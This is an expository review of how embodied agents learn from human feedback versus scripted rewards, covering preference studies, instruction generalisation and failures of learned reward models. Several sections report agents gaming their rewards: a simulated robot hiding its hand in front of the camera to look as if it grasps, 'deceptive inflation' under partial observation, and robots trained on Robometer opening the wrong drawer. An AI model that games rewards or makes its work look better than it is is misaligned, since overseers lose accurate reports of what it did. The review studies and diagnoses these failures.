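In the Playhouse update, the computer works out this advantage from rewards and expected returns. In COACH, the person supplies it directly.

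Interpreting feedback as value or as advantage leads to different behaviour when a teacher's standards rise. At first, an owner may praise a dog for staying on the path. A month later, the dog always stays on the path, and the owner says nothing. A learner that interprets feedback as value would conclude that staying on the path has become less worthwhile, while one that interprets it as advantage would conclude that this is now normal and keep doing it.

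Reading feedback as advantage fits changing standards better, but it makes old feedback hard to reuse. Many of the Playhouse marks describe the behaviour of a cloned agent, and a mark that meant "better than usual" for that agent might describe below-average behaviour for its improved successor. DeepMind's team instead read each mark as a comparison between two moments of the same episode, which doesn't depend on how well the current agent usually behaves.

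### Letting people explain their preferences

A single mark or preference doesn't show which aspect of the behaviour a person liked. Two robot studies from 2026 also collected this information.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its scripted task reward paid for progress and arrival and penalised collisions, among other things. For the human reward, people compared 350 pairs of routes through identical scenes and chose reasons for their preferences, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A network learned to predict both the preferences and the reasons, and the vehicle then trained on a weighted sum of the task reward and the human reward:

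$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_t^{\text{human}}$$

With the task reward alone, the vehicle reached the goal in 67.5% of test runs. Adding the human reward with $\lambda = 0.2$ raised this to 77.5%, while the average path length barely changed, from 11.02 to 10.92. Example routes show the vehicle keeping further from obstacles, but the comparison doesn't include an average clearance for the vehicle trained on the task reward alone.

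The team also tested different ways of training the human reward. Some versions included a smoothing term, which penalised large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next. Three annotators then compared pairs of routes without knowing which policy had produced them. These are the results with $\lambda = 0.2$:

| What trained the human reward | Success | Clearance | Annotators' preference rate |
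|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| Preferences and smoothing | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| Preferences, reasons and smoothing | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

A human reward fitted to preferences alone did no better than the task reward by itself, and annotators usually disliked the result. Adding reasons helped when there was no smoothing, but smoothing without reasons did about as well as the full method. With only 350 comparisons, the main problem may have been an erratic reward model rather than a lack of reasons. The study doesn't show that the vehicle needed human feedback to keep its distance, because the task reward already penalized getting close to obstacles and a programmer could have tried increasing that penalty.

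In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name the dimensions they were judging. In one task, a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate. One attempt may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. It's hard to say which is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic and which kept hold of the toast. For this task, people compared 295 pairs of attempts and made 1,477 judgements, about five per pair, using 41 different labels.

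A single reward model, trained on all these judgements, takes a recording and a label such as "speed" and outputs a score for that dimension. The policy then learned to copy the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores as an extra input. To get good behaviour from the trained policy, the user gives it high scores as input. In the Playhouse method, by contrast, the agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise one number.

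On four tasks with a physical robot arm, the approach beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method. The robots also behaved differently. When setting a table, robots trained only on success or failure learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates instead of setting them down gently. This is more direct evidence about how robots carry out a task than the Playhouse study offers, because the researchers saw carelessness in robots that had learned where everything should go.

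Part of the benefit came from using preferences instead of success labels. In a simulated task of putting two objects into the right containers in the right order, the methods that learned from success labels succeeded at most 17% of the time. Learning from overall preferences raised this to 79%, and learning from preferences on named dimensions raised it to 84%, but the difference between those two is well within the margin of error.

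Naming dimensions made a clearer difference when the user wanted a combination that was missing from the recordings. In another simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The recordings showed fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the researchers asked for a fast placement on the right, the policy trained on named dimensions was faster than any right-peg recording, while a policy trained on overall preferences was not. The policy trained on named dimensions could also switch to the left peg on request, without further training.

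People's standards changed as the robot improved, much as the advantage reading of feedback would predict. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first judged whether each fold happened, then moved on to wrinkles and alignment once folding was reliable. A fixed success check would have kept testing only whether the folds happened, but Torne and colleagues could add the new criteria to the next round of training.

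## Which signal carries over to natural human instructions

People who did not help train an agent will phrase requests in their own way. The scripted-reward agent in the Playhouse comparison handled such requests poorly, but the comparison could not show why, because that agent had both a different source of reward and a narrower range of training instructions than the human-feedback agent. Other studies come closer to separating these two factors, and one varies what the agent knows about language before reinforcement learning begins.

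An agent that has learned to obey "Put the cup near me" can meet four kinds of novelty. A person might word the request differently, as in "Could you pop the mug down by my chair?" The request might involve an object the agent never handled in training, such as a thermos flask. The agent might have to work in another house or another game, where things look and work differently. It might also need to hold a two-way conversation, asking "Which cup?" and acting on the answer. Success with one kind of novelty doesn't guarantee success with the others.

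### Users as judges

Suhr and Artzi (2023), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, had people judge an agent while using it in CerealBar, a 3D game in which a leader and a follower collect matching sets of cards. A person played the leader and typed instructions, and the agent played the follower. As the agent moved, the leader could press one button to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learned from these presses without a reward model.

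People press buttons late and irregularly, so the computer allowed 0.2 seconds for their reactions. It gave action $i$ the reward

$$r_i = \text{sgn} \sum \{ f_j : w_i < t_j - 0.2 \le w_{i+1} \}$$

where $f_j$ is 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, $t_j$ is the time of the press, and $w_i$ is the time when the leader saw action $i$ begin. Most actions without a reward took over the next one that followed within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward from 63% to 82%.

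The agent's discount factor was zero, so it had no reason to walk back and forth collecting praise, as the dog on the garden path would. Each update moved the policy in the direction

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\right) r \, \nabla \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a)$$

The fraction corrects for old experience, much as in the Playhouse agent's training, so an old complaint about a behaviour counts for less once the agent has mostly stopped doing it.

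The main experiment ran for 11 rounds and covered 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, with a pool of 108 workers. After each round, the researchers retrained the agent on all the data so far, and workers judged a sample of its attempts. The share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%.

Some of that gain could have come from people learning to give instructions the agent could follow. To check, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents at the same time, without telling leaders which one they had. The first agent now scored 70.4%, although it had not changed, and the last scored 83.6%. The researchers attribute roughly a fifth of the improvement to the users.

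The users' language did change. Instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5% to 3.7% of the total, and those that mentioned an object such as a tree or a pond fell from 17.9% to 13.5%. The researchers also tested the agents on a fixed set of instructions that people had written for human followers in earlier games. An attempt scored zero if the agent selected the wrong cards and otherwise $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between where the agent and the human follower stopped. On a 100-point scale, the average score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4, so easier instructions from users don't fully explain the agent's improvement.

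A second experiment compared several ways of training the agent. One version learned from additional recordings of human pairs instead of from feedback, with the same number of games per round. Over the three rounds in which the researchers deployed it, this version improved about as much as the one trained on feedback. So feedback on the agent's own attempts was roughly as useful as demonstrations, and it cost less to collect.

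People had written the practice instructions for both versions, which may matter more than the source of the learning signal. The study shows that live human feedback can improve an agent's response to natural instructions. It doesn't show that a scripted reward would have done worse, because no version used one.

### Judging unfamiliar requests

A live user can judge whatever they have just asked for, but a reward model has to generalise from earlier judgements. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) measured how well this works in the Playhouse. They trained two success detectors, networks that classify recordings by whether the agent did what the setter asked. The training data came from people's verdicts on 546,887 recordings of movement tasks.

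One detector was custom-designed for the Playhouse. The other was Flamingo, a vision-language model pretrained on web data, which the researchers trained further to answer questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of successes labelled correctly and the percentage of failures labelled correctly. Guessing scores 50%, and people score only about 88% because raters disagree with each other.

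Balanced accuracy also determines how strong an incentive the detector would give an agent. Suppose the agent earns 1 when the detector reports success and 0 otherwise. Then the average difference in reward between a real success and a real failure is

$$P(\text{paid} \mid \text{success}) - P(\text{paid} \mid \text{failure}) = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the published accuracies.

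| Recordings in the test | Accuracy, custom detector | Accuracy, Flamingo | Incentive, custom detector | Incentive, Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New episodes like those in training | 80.6% | 83.4% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| New agents, unfamiliar tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The recordings in the first two rows include rephrased versions of training tasks, so both detectors seem to cope with new wording, although the study does not score rephrased tasks separately. Unfamiliar tasks were much harder to judge. One asked the agent to arrange objects in a square, when the training data had only other shapes, such as arcs and triangles. Another asked it to hit a candle with a pillow, when no training instruction contained the word "hit". The new agents probably did not cause the difficulty, because both detectors judged them accurately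 on familiar tasks.

An agent that practised the unfamiliar tasks with the custom detector would, on average, receive as much reward for failing as for succeeding. Pretraining helped, but the incentive Flamingo gave for succeeding was still less than a third of its usual size.

Du and colleagues did not test the 2022 comparison's reward model, which learned from raters' marks on individual moments. That model also lacked web-scale pretraining, so it might have similar trouble with unfamiliar tasks. Training with setter replay would not have revealed any such weakness, because the agent practised on the kinds of request that raters had already marked.

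A scripted reward has nearly the opposite strengths to human feedback. The distance check for "Put an X near a Y" works for any object whose position the simulator knows, even if no person has judged an attempt with that object. But it can't judge any other request, and a programmer has to connect each new phrasing of the same request to it.

The researchers did not train a Playhouse agent with either detector, so the table's last two columns are only a calculation. They did use each detector to select successful demonstrations for a real gear-inserting robot arm to copy. For the large gear, Flamingo had a balanced accuracy of 95.0% and a specialised detector 99.1%, yet the resulting policies succeeded 30% and 33% of the time over 100 attempts. Once a detector is fairly accurate, a few more points of accuracy may make little difference to the policy.

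### Recorded and imitated setters

One experiment in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* kept a human-feedback reward but took the practice instructions from a cloned setter instead of replaying instructions from people. Solvers that practised with the cloned setter did as well as those that practised with replayed instructions in live sessions and on the original, easier STS, but worse on the 162 challenging scenarios.

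A network that learns to predict what people say tends to give rare requests a low probability, so solvers that practised with the cloned setter probably received few of them. But the paper doesn't measure how varied the cloned setter's requests were. Those requests may also have been incoherent or impossible more often than a person's, which would have wasted some of the practice.

The result makes it more plausible that narrow practice caused the scripted agent's trouble. The cloned setter could, in principle, produce any request a person might type, yet its solvers still fell behind on hard requests. The scripted agent practised on only six templates, so it would probably have fallen further behind, regardless of what judged its attempts.

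The result also shows the risk of evaluating agents only in live sessions. If people mostly make ordinary requests, an agent with narrower training can look as good as one with broader training until someone asks for something unusual.

### Prior knowledge of language

Hill and colleagues kept the scripted reward and the templates fixed and varied how the agent processed text. Their putting task took place in a room with a bed, a tray and three movable objects. The agent practised on commands such as "Put a train on the bed", which used 19 different words in all. To collect natural instructions, they showed people a red object and a white bed or tray, and had them ask somebody to put the object on the bed or tray without mentioning the colours. These instructions contained 180 different words and many typing errors, as in "place the rail on tthe bed".

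The simplest agents learned a separate representation for each whole word. Others split words into pieces, so that an agent might still recognise part of a misspelled word. The most sophisticated used BERT, whose representation of each word depends on the rest of the sentence. The researchers left BERT's parameters unchanged, so that training on a few templates could not degrade what it had learned from ordinary text. Some agents also trained with typing noise, which replaced each letter of a command with one from a neighbouring key 1% of the time.

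All of these agents carried out at least 97% of the original template commands. Their scores on new wording varied far more:

| How the agent processed text | Synonyms for both nouns | People's own instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 3% | 36% |
| Word pieces, no pretraining | 10% | 42% |
| Word pieces and typing noise, no pretraining | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, averaged over the words | 57% | 49% |
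| BERT with an extra layer combining words and images | 47% | 43% |
| The same, with typing noise | 70% | 70% |
| Human players | not tested | 69% |
| Putting a random object in a random place | 17% | 17% |

Pretraining made by far the biggest difference on instructions with synonyms, such as "Put a locomotive on the bunk". An agent that has seen only the words "train" and "bed" cannot work out what "locomotive" and "bunk" mean, but BERT was pretrained on ordinary text that contains them.

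Pretraining mattered less for the instructions that people typed themselves. Many of these reused a word from the template, which helped the simpler agents. The BERT agents trained without typing noise scored between 43% and 54%, no better than an agent trained with typing noise but no pretraining. The best agent had both pretraining and typing noise. Natural instructions are therefore difficult partly because of typing errors, which the researchers could simulate with randomly generated ones.

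The human score of 69% is a rough estimate from five testers, and some of their failures came from ambiguous instructions. For example, one instruction was to put "a toy" on the bed when any of the objects could have been a toy. The best agent's score was probably close to the highest possible on this test.

A script judged these tests as well, so the scores don't show whether the people who wrote the instructions would have been satisfied.

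### Scripted rewards in SIMA 2

SIMA 2 challenges a simple reading of the 2022 result, that agents trained on scripted rewards will struggle with human requests. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, is a single agent that follows natural-language instructions in many video games (Google DeepMind, 2024). *SIMA 2* reports that the new agent roughly doubled SIMA 1's average success rate and came close to human performance in the games it had trained on.

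SIMA 2's reinforcement learning used verified rewards, which come from scripted checks, mostly on tasks that people had suggested. This is close to pairing scripted rewards with human requests, a combination missing from the Playhouse comparison. The match isn't exact, because the team could use only suggestions that somebody could write a check for.

The agent improved about as much on tests judged by human raters as on tests judged by code. The team used human raters for tasks that code could not easily check, so the verified rewards probably did not cover those tasks directly. If reinforcement learning had only taught the agent to satisfy its detectors, the improvement might well have disappeared on the human-rated tasks.

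But reinforcement learning may not have caused much of the improvement. SIMA 2 started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a pretrained vision-language model, whereas SIMA 1 learned language from scratch and was limited to the vocabulary in its training data. Before reinforcement learning, SIMA 2 also had supervised training on recorded human play and on a smaller set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue.

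Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself. Without training on the games, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The later training therefore mattered, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from supervised training and how much from verified rewards.

The team compared the agent before and after reinforcement learning only on text benchmarks, to see whether it had lost any of Gemini's general abilities. Its coding score fell from 4.0% to 8.4% below the original Gemini model's, while its mathematics score rose from 25.5% to 15.4% below. The paper has no such comparison for tasks in the games, so we can't tell how much of the improvement there came from the verified rewards.

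*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning by comparing it with supervised training for a pretrained VLA model on pick-and-place tasks. The tests include unseen objects and containers, unfamiliar tables and textures, and new phrasings of the instructions. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the results as showing that reinforcement learning generalised substantially better, both in understanding what to do and in carrying it out, but required far more resources for training.

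This makes it more plausible that the last stage of SIMA 2's training helped it generalise. But a robot arm that picks things up is very different from an agent that plays several video games. The study also compares reinforcement learning with imitation, rather than a human reward with a scripted one.

SIMA 2 therefore shows that an agent trained with scripted rewards can follow varied human requests. It doesn't show that scripted rewards work as well as human feedback would have, because the team did not train a version with a reward fitted to people's judgements of the same tasks.

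### Wording, objects, worlds and conversation

The studies cover the four kinds of novelty unevenly. In the table, "Examples" means the researchers showed the agent succeeding but did not report a success rate.

| Study | New wording | New objects | New worlds | Two-way conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi | Yes, live | No | No | No |
| Du and colleagues (judge only) | Yes | Yes, mixed with other new tasks | No | No |
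| Recorded and cloned setters | Yes, live and recorded | No | No | Possible in live sessions, no separate score |
| Hill and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *SIMA 2* | Examples | Only as part of new worlds | Yes | Examples |
| *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* | Yes | Yes | New tables and textures | No |

New wording is the best studied, and an agent can evidently learn to handle it with either human feedback or scripted rewards. Its prior knowledge of language seems to matter more than the type of reward. SIMA 2 followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. Both abilities very probably come from Gemini.

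*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) tested agents in a simple grid world on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes, which had not been goals in training. The agents learned by imitation from a mixture of good and flawed demonstrations, with feedback on the actions. Some agents received numerical rewards, and others received sentences explaining what was right or wrong. The two kinds of feedback worked about equally well when the agents received them equally often. Rules generated both kinds, so the result concerns the form of the feedback and not whether a person gave it.

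The main evidence for new worlds is SIMA 2's performance in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on a set of Minecraft tasks. The team had kept both games out of all of SIMA 2's training, including reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points in each. In Minecraft, it completed at least some attempts in 26 of the 50 task categories, while SIMA 1 did so in only two.

Gemini's training data probably includes a great deal about Minecraft, which would help SIMA 2 recognize a zombie, for example. This is less likely to explain the gain in ASKA, because that game first became available in June 2024. Code judged the tests in both games, so they show that the agent could complete tasks that code can check in a new game, but they don't measure whether people found it helpful.

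The evidence on conversation is the weakest. Suhr and Artzi's follower could not speak, and Hill and colleagues gave their agents a single command at a time. Playhouse solvers could speak, but a replayed setter could not answer them. The cloned setter could react to what the solver said, yet solvers trained with it did no better in live sessions. Either people rarely needed a conversation in those five-minute sessions, or the cloned setter's replies were too poor to learn from.

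SIMA 2 can talk with its user as it plays. In the game *No Man's Sky*, a user asked it to look at some egg-shaped objects and report what they were made of. It walked over, read the text on the screen and replied that they were plants containing carbon. It can also ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous.

The verified reward probably contributed little to SIMA 2's conversational skills. The dialogue tasks in its reinforcement learning paired a single screenshot with a question and an answer that people had suggested, so the agent practised answering questions but not holding a conversation. Gemini could already handle longer exchanges well, and the examples that the larger Gemini model had written also included them. A script can check whether "carbon" is the right answer much more easily than whether a clarifying question was worth asking. Human raters can judge such a question,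 as they did in the Playhouse, but none of these studies reports how often an agent made good use of the reply.

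## How learned reward models fail when an agent optimises them

Engineers fit a reward model to recorded behaviour, but training then changes how the agent behaves. If the model overrates something that was rare in the recordings, an agent that happens to do it will earn a high reward and do it more often. Hand-written checks have loopholes too, as the flipped Lego brick showed. A reward model adds another source of error because it only approximates whatever judged the recordings.

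Christiano and colleagues saw the effect when they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. In Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The comparisons in these tests came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result. The reward model had learned only part of that score, perhaps because the agent lost many points and won few early in training.

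### Mistakes by the judge and mistakes in copying the judge

Reward models can learn the mistakes of the people who give feedback. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People watching the video approved, and the reward model learned to reward this behaviour.

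The two failures need different remedies. Comparisons of later play would have given the Pong model the data it lacked. More comparisons from the same camera would only have made the grasping model better at predicting people's mistaken approval. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth. A scripted reward would not have needed the lines if it read the positions of the fingers and the object from the simulator.

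A robot experiment gives a rough idea of how much less an agent can improve when an imperfect reward model replaces a human judge. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm with rewards from a person who judged every attempt, and separately with scores from their reward model, RoboReward 8B. On a task of moving a toy monkey onto a towel, success rose from 5% to 75% with the person's rewards and to 50% with the model's. On opening a drawer, it rose from 10% to 90% with the person's rewards and to 80% with the model's. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so chance could account for some of the difference. The rewards also differed in format, as the person marked each attempt a success or failure while the model scored it from 1 to 5.

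### When the judge sees only part of the scene

Lang and colleagues analysed the general case in which raters can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about their 2024 paper, summarises the concern that human feedback can encourage an agent to do bad things that look better than they are.

Their argument compares the return an agent really achieves with the return a person believes it achieved after watching. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which people overestimate a policy's return, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

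$$J_{\text{believed}} = J_{\text{true}} + E^+ - E^-$$

If the reward model copies people's beliefs perfectly and training finds the policy with the highest believed return, that policy's believed return is at least as high as that of the policy that is best by people's real preferences. If the trained policy's true return is lower, its overestimation error minus its underestimation error, $E^+ - E^-$, must be larger. People therefore overestimate the trained policy more, underestimate it less, or both.

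Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation. Scott Emmons, a co-author, explains in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (AXRP, 2024) that the increase is measured against the policy that is optimal by people's actual preferences. Suppose a real grasp works seven times out of ten and the camera shows the result clearly, so its true and believed returns are both 0.7. If holding the hand in front of the ball looks like a grasp nine times out of ten, its believed return is 0.9 and its true return is zero. Training on beliefs favours the fake grasp, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

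In the other case, called overjustification, the agent gives up real performance to make its good work visible. For example, if a robot puts cups away in a cupboard the camera can't see into, raters may assume it missed a few. A robot that held each cup up to the camera first would get better ratings but put away fewer cups.

The result assumes that the reward model is a perfect copy and that training finds the exact optimum, neither of which happens in practice. It also doesn't predict how often raters will be fooled. But it shows that these failures can remain even after engineers remove every error in the copy. The Playhouse raters saw only the solver's camera view, so they could have made the same kind of mistake.

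### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can also be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose its average error over the training recordings is $\varepsilon$, and a behaviour makes up a share $p$ of them. The average error on that behaviour can be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.1 for a behaviour that makes up a tenth of the recordings, but 10 for one that makes up a thousandth. An agent that discovers the rare behaviour and repeats it can get much of its reward from an error that added little to the average.

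Regret is the true return an agent loses by following its learned policy instead of the best one. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2025 that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason for caution about testing reward models on accuracy alone.

A low average error $\varepsilon$ on the recordings would guarantee low regret if the recordings covered every behaviour well. If every behaviour made up a share of at least $p_{\min}$ of the recordings, the regret could not exceed $2\varepsilon/p_{\min}$. The factor of 2 is there because the model could both underrate the best behaviour and overrate a worse one. But a robot can move in so many ways that $p_{\min}$ is practically zero, so the guarantee is useless without further assumptions.

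A reward model's accuracy is still of some use to developers. In simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between this accuracy and the success rate of policies trained with the model. But the success rate doesn't measure what the robot does when it fails.

### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues studied those failures. Their experiment compares a learned reward with a scripted one more cleanly than the Playhouse study did, because it held the starting policy, task, learning algorithm and amount of practice constant.

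In the main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. An unsuccessful attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further.

The learned reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots. It takes eight video frames and the instruction, and outputs the probability that the robot has succeeded. The scripted reward, which the team calls completion, is how far the middle drawer is open at the end, divided by 54 millimetres and capped at 1. Each run had 5,040 practice attempts. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

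| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The small rise in wrong-object failures with the completion reward could easily be chance. Every Robometer run raised both successes and wrong-object failures, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. Across all eight runs, Robometer led to 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than completion.

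Even these figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. In the original five runs, the share of all attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points with completion.

The researchers then tried the policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without any further training. Each row covers 120 trials.

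| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. The difference in success is well within the margin of error.

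### What Robometer and RoboReward learned from

Neither reward model simply predicts human marks, so the drawer experiment provides limited evidence about human feedback. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained theirs on more than a million recordings, mostly of robots but also of people. For a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the progress target at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the label comes from elapsed time rather than anyone's judgement of that frame. Most recordings of failed attempts had no progress labels. The model learned from them through comparisons that ranked a successful attempt at the same instruction higher. The team also made artificial failures by pairing videos with instructions for other tasks and playing parts of videos backwards.

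RoboReward's training set of about 45,000 examples included robot runs that human evaluators had scored. Most of its other videos were demonstrations, which automatically received the top score of 5. To create examples with lower scores, the team cut some videos short and had language models write new instructions that the robot had only partly carried out or not carried out at all.

The Playhouse reward model had more direct human guidance because raters were supposed to give a negative mark when the agent picked up the wrong object. That should have helped, but DeepMind's team did not report how often the agent acted on the wrong object before and after training. The drawer experiment therefore shows a risk for learned visual rewards, but not that the Playhouse agent had this problem.

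Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues already knew that RoboReward had this weakness. In their real-robot test, it often gave the highest score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. The robot reached 85% success when trained with Robometer, compared with 55% with RoboReward. The drawer results show that Robometer has a similar fault, though it may well have been the better reward for the real-robot task.

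### How good accuracy hid the problem

Robometer passed a standard accuracy test on the starting policy's attempts. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Of the 424 failures, however, 352 were ordinary ones, in which the robot usually made little progress, and only 72 were wrong-object failures. Successes beat ordinary failures 91.4% of the time but beat wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted average:

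$$\frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 + \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 \approx 0.85$$

When the researchers also rescored a larger set of videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the average score for successful drawer openings fell to almost zero. With "open the top drawer", videos in which the robot had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.747, higher than the 0.602 average for those in which it had opened the top drawer without completing the original task. The score depended heavily on whether the task was to open a drawer, but not on whether the right drawer was open.

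### The exponential tilt

It may seem odd that training increased wrong-object failures when Robometer scored successes slightly higher. A simple model of fine-tuning explains it. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \ln \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a whole attempt, $r(\tau)$ is its score, and a larger $\beta$ means gentler training. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total, so $r(\tau) - \beta \ln(\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau))$ must be the same for every attempt. Rearranging gives the exponential tilt:

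$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When training is gentle, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. Adding up all the attempts with outcome $c$, and dividing by the total so that the shares still sum to 1, gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average score for that outcome and $\bar r$ is the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall average, whether or not it scores above success.

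Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. With $\beta = 2$, successes grow by a factor of $1 + (0.64 - 0.32)/2 = 1.16$ and wrong-object failures by $1 + (0.61 - 0.32)/2 \approx 1.15$. The remaining failures averaged 0.18, a figure derived from the others.

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 20.0% |
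| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 63.9% |

Training therefore turns low-scoring failures into both successes and wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues saw this when they trained another starting policy, which had already been trained with learned rewards. Across five runs on the same test conditions, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

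The full exponential formula gave reasonable estimates for the main drawer task. When the researchers matched it to the actual rise in Robometer's score, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the real increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula underestimated wrong-object failures, possibly because it can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while real training can also create new ones.

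Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In separate experiments, the agent could choose only among 24 fixed noise patterns that steered the robot's movements. In one Robometer run, the agent narrowed its choice to the highest-scoring patterns. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. With completion as the reward, the same setup produced 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. A developer would probably notice a collapse like the one in the Robometer run, but in the milder case the rising success rate hides the damage.

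### Predicting the failure in a stacking task

Before training, Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions about a second task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the usual alternative to stacking the target was stacking the decoy. The useful comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes, not between the target's score and the average over all attempts.

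Robometer, a learned reward model, tended to score a stack higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. When a nearly red decoy stood there, stacking it scored 0.67 on average, while stacking the target scored 0.55. As expected from these scores, training with Robometer raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. Training with a scripted reward for stacking the target cube eliminated them. When the two cubes swapped places, training with Robometer also eliminated wrong-object stacks, and success reached 88%.

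In a third version, the target was back in the lower-scoring position, but the decoy was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube much lower. Because the policy tended to use the same position for both decoys, the combined scores favoured the target. As predicted, wrong-object stacks again fell to zero, and success reached 84%. Whether a reward model is harmful can therefore depend on how the objects are arranged, so a successful test in one arrangement is weak evidence that the model will work in another.

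### A check before training

The rule leads to a test that developers can run before any reinforcement learning:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score for wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts they could replace. For the drawer, that means all attempts. For stacking, it means stacks of the target cube.

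If the wrong-object average is higher, training will probably make those failures more common. In the experiments, making this prediction took between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough that a person could label the videos by hand on a real robot. One training run took 5,040 attempts. The prediction was right in all nine comparisons, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training.

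The nine comparisons cover only two tasks, though, and the test works only for failures that someone has already thought of. If nobody labels attempts in which the robot scratches the cabinet, a developer won't find out whether those attempts score above average.

Training less doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures and successes both increased from the first checkpoint onwards. The researchers also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction. That made things worse, since the difference was usually larger for wrong-object failures than for successes.

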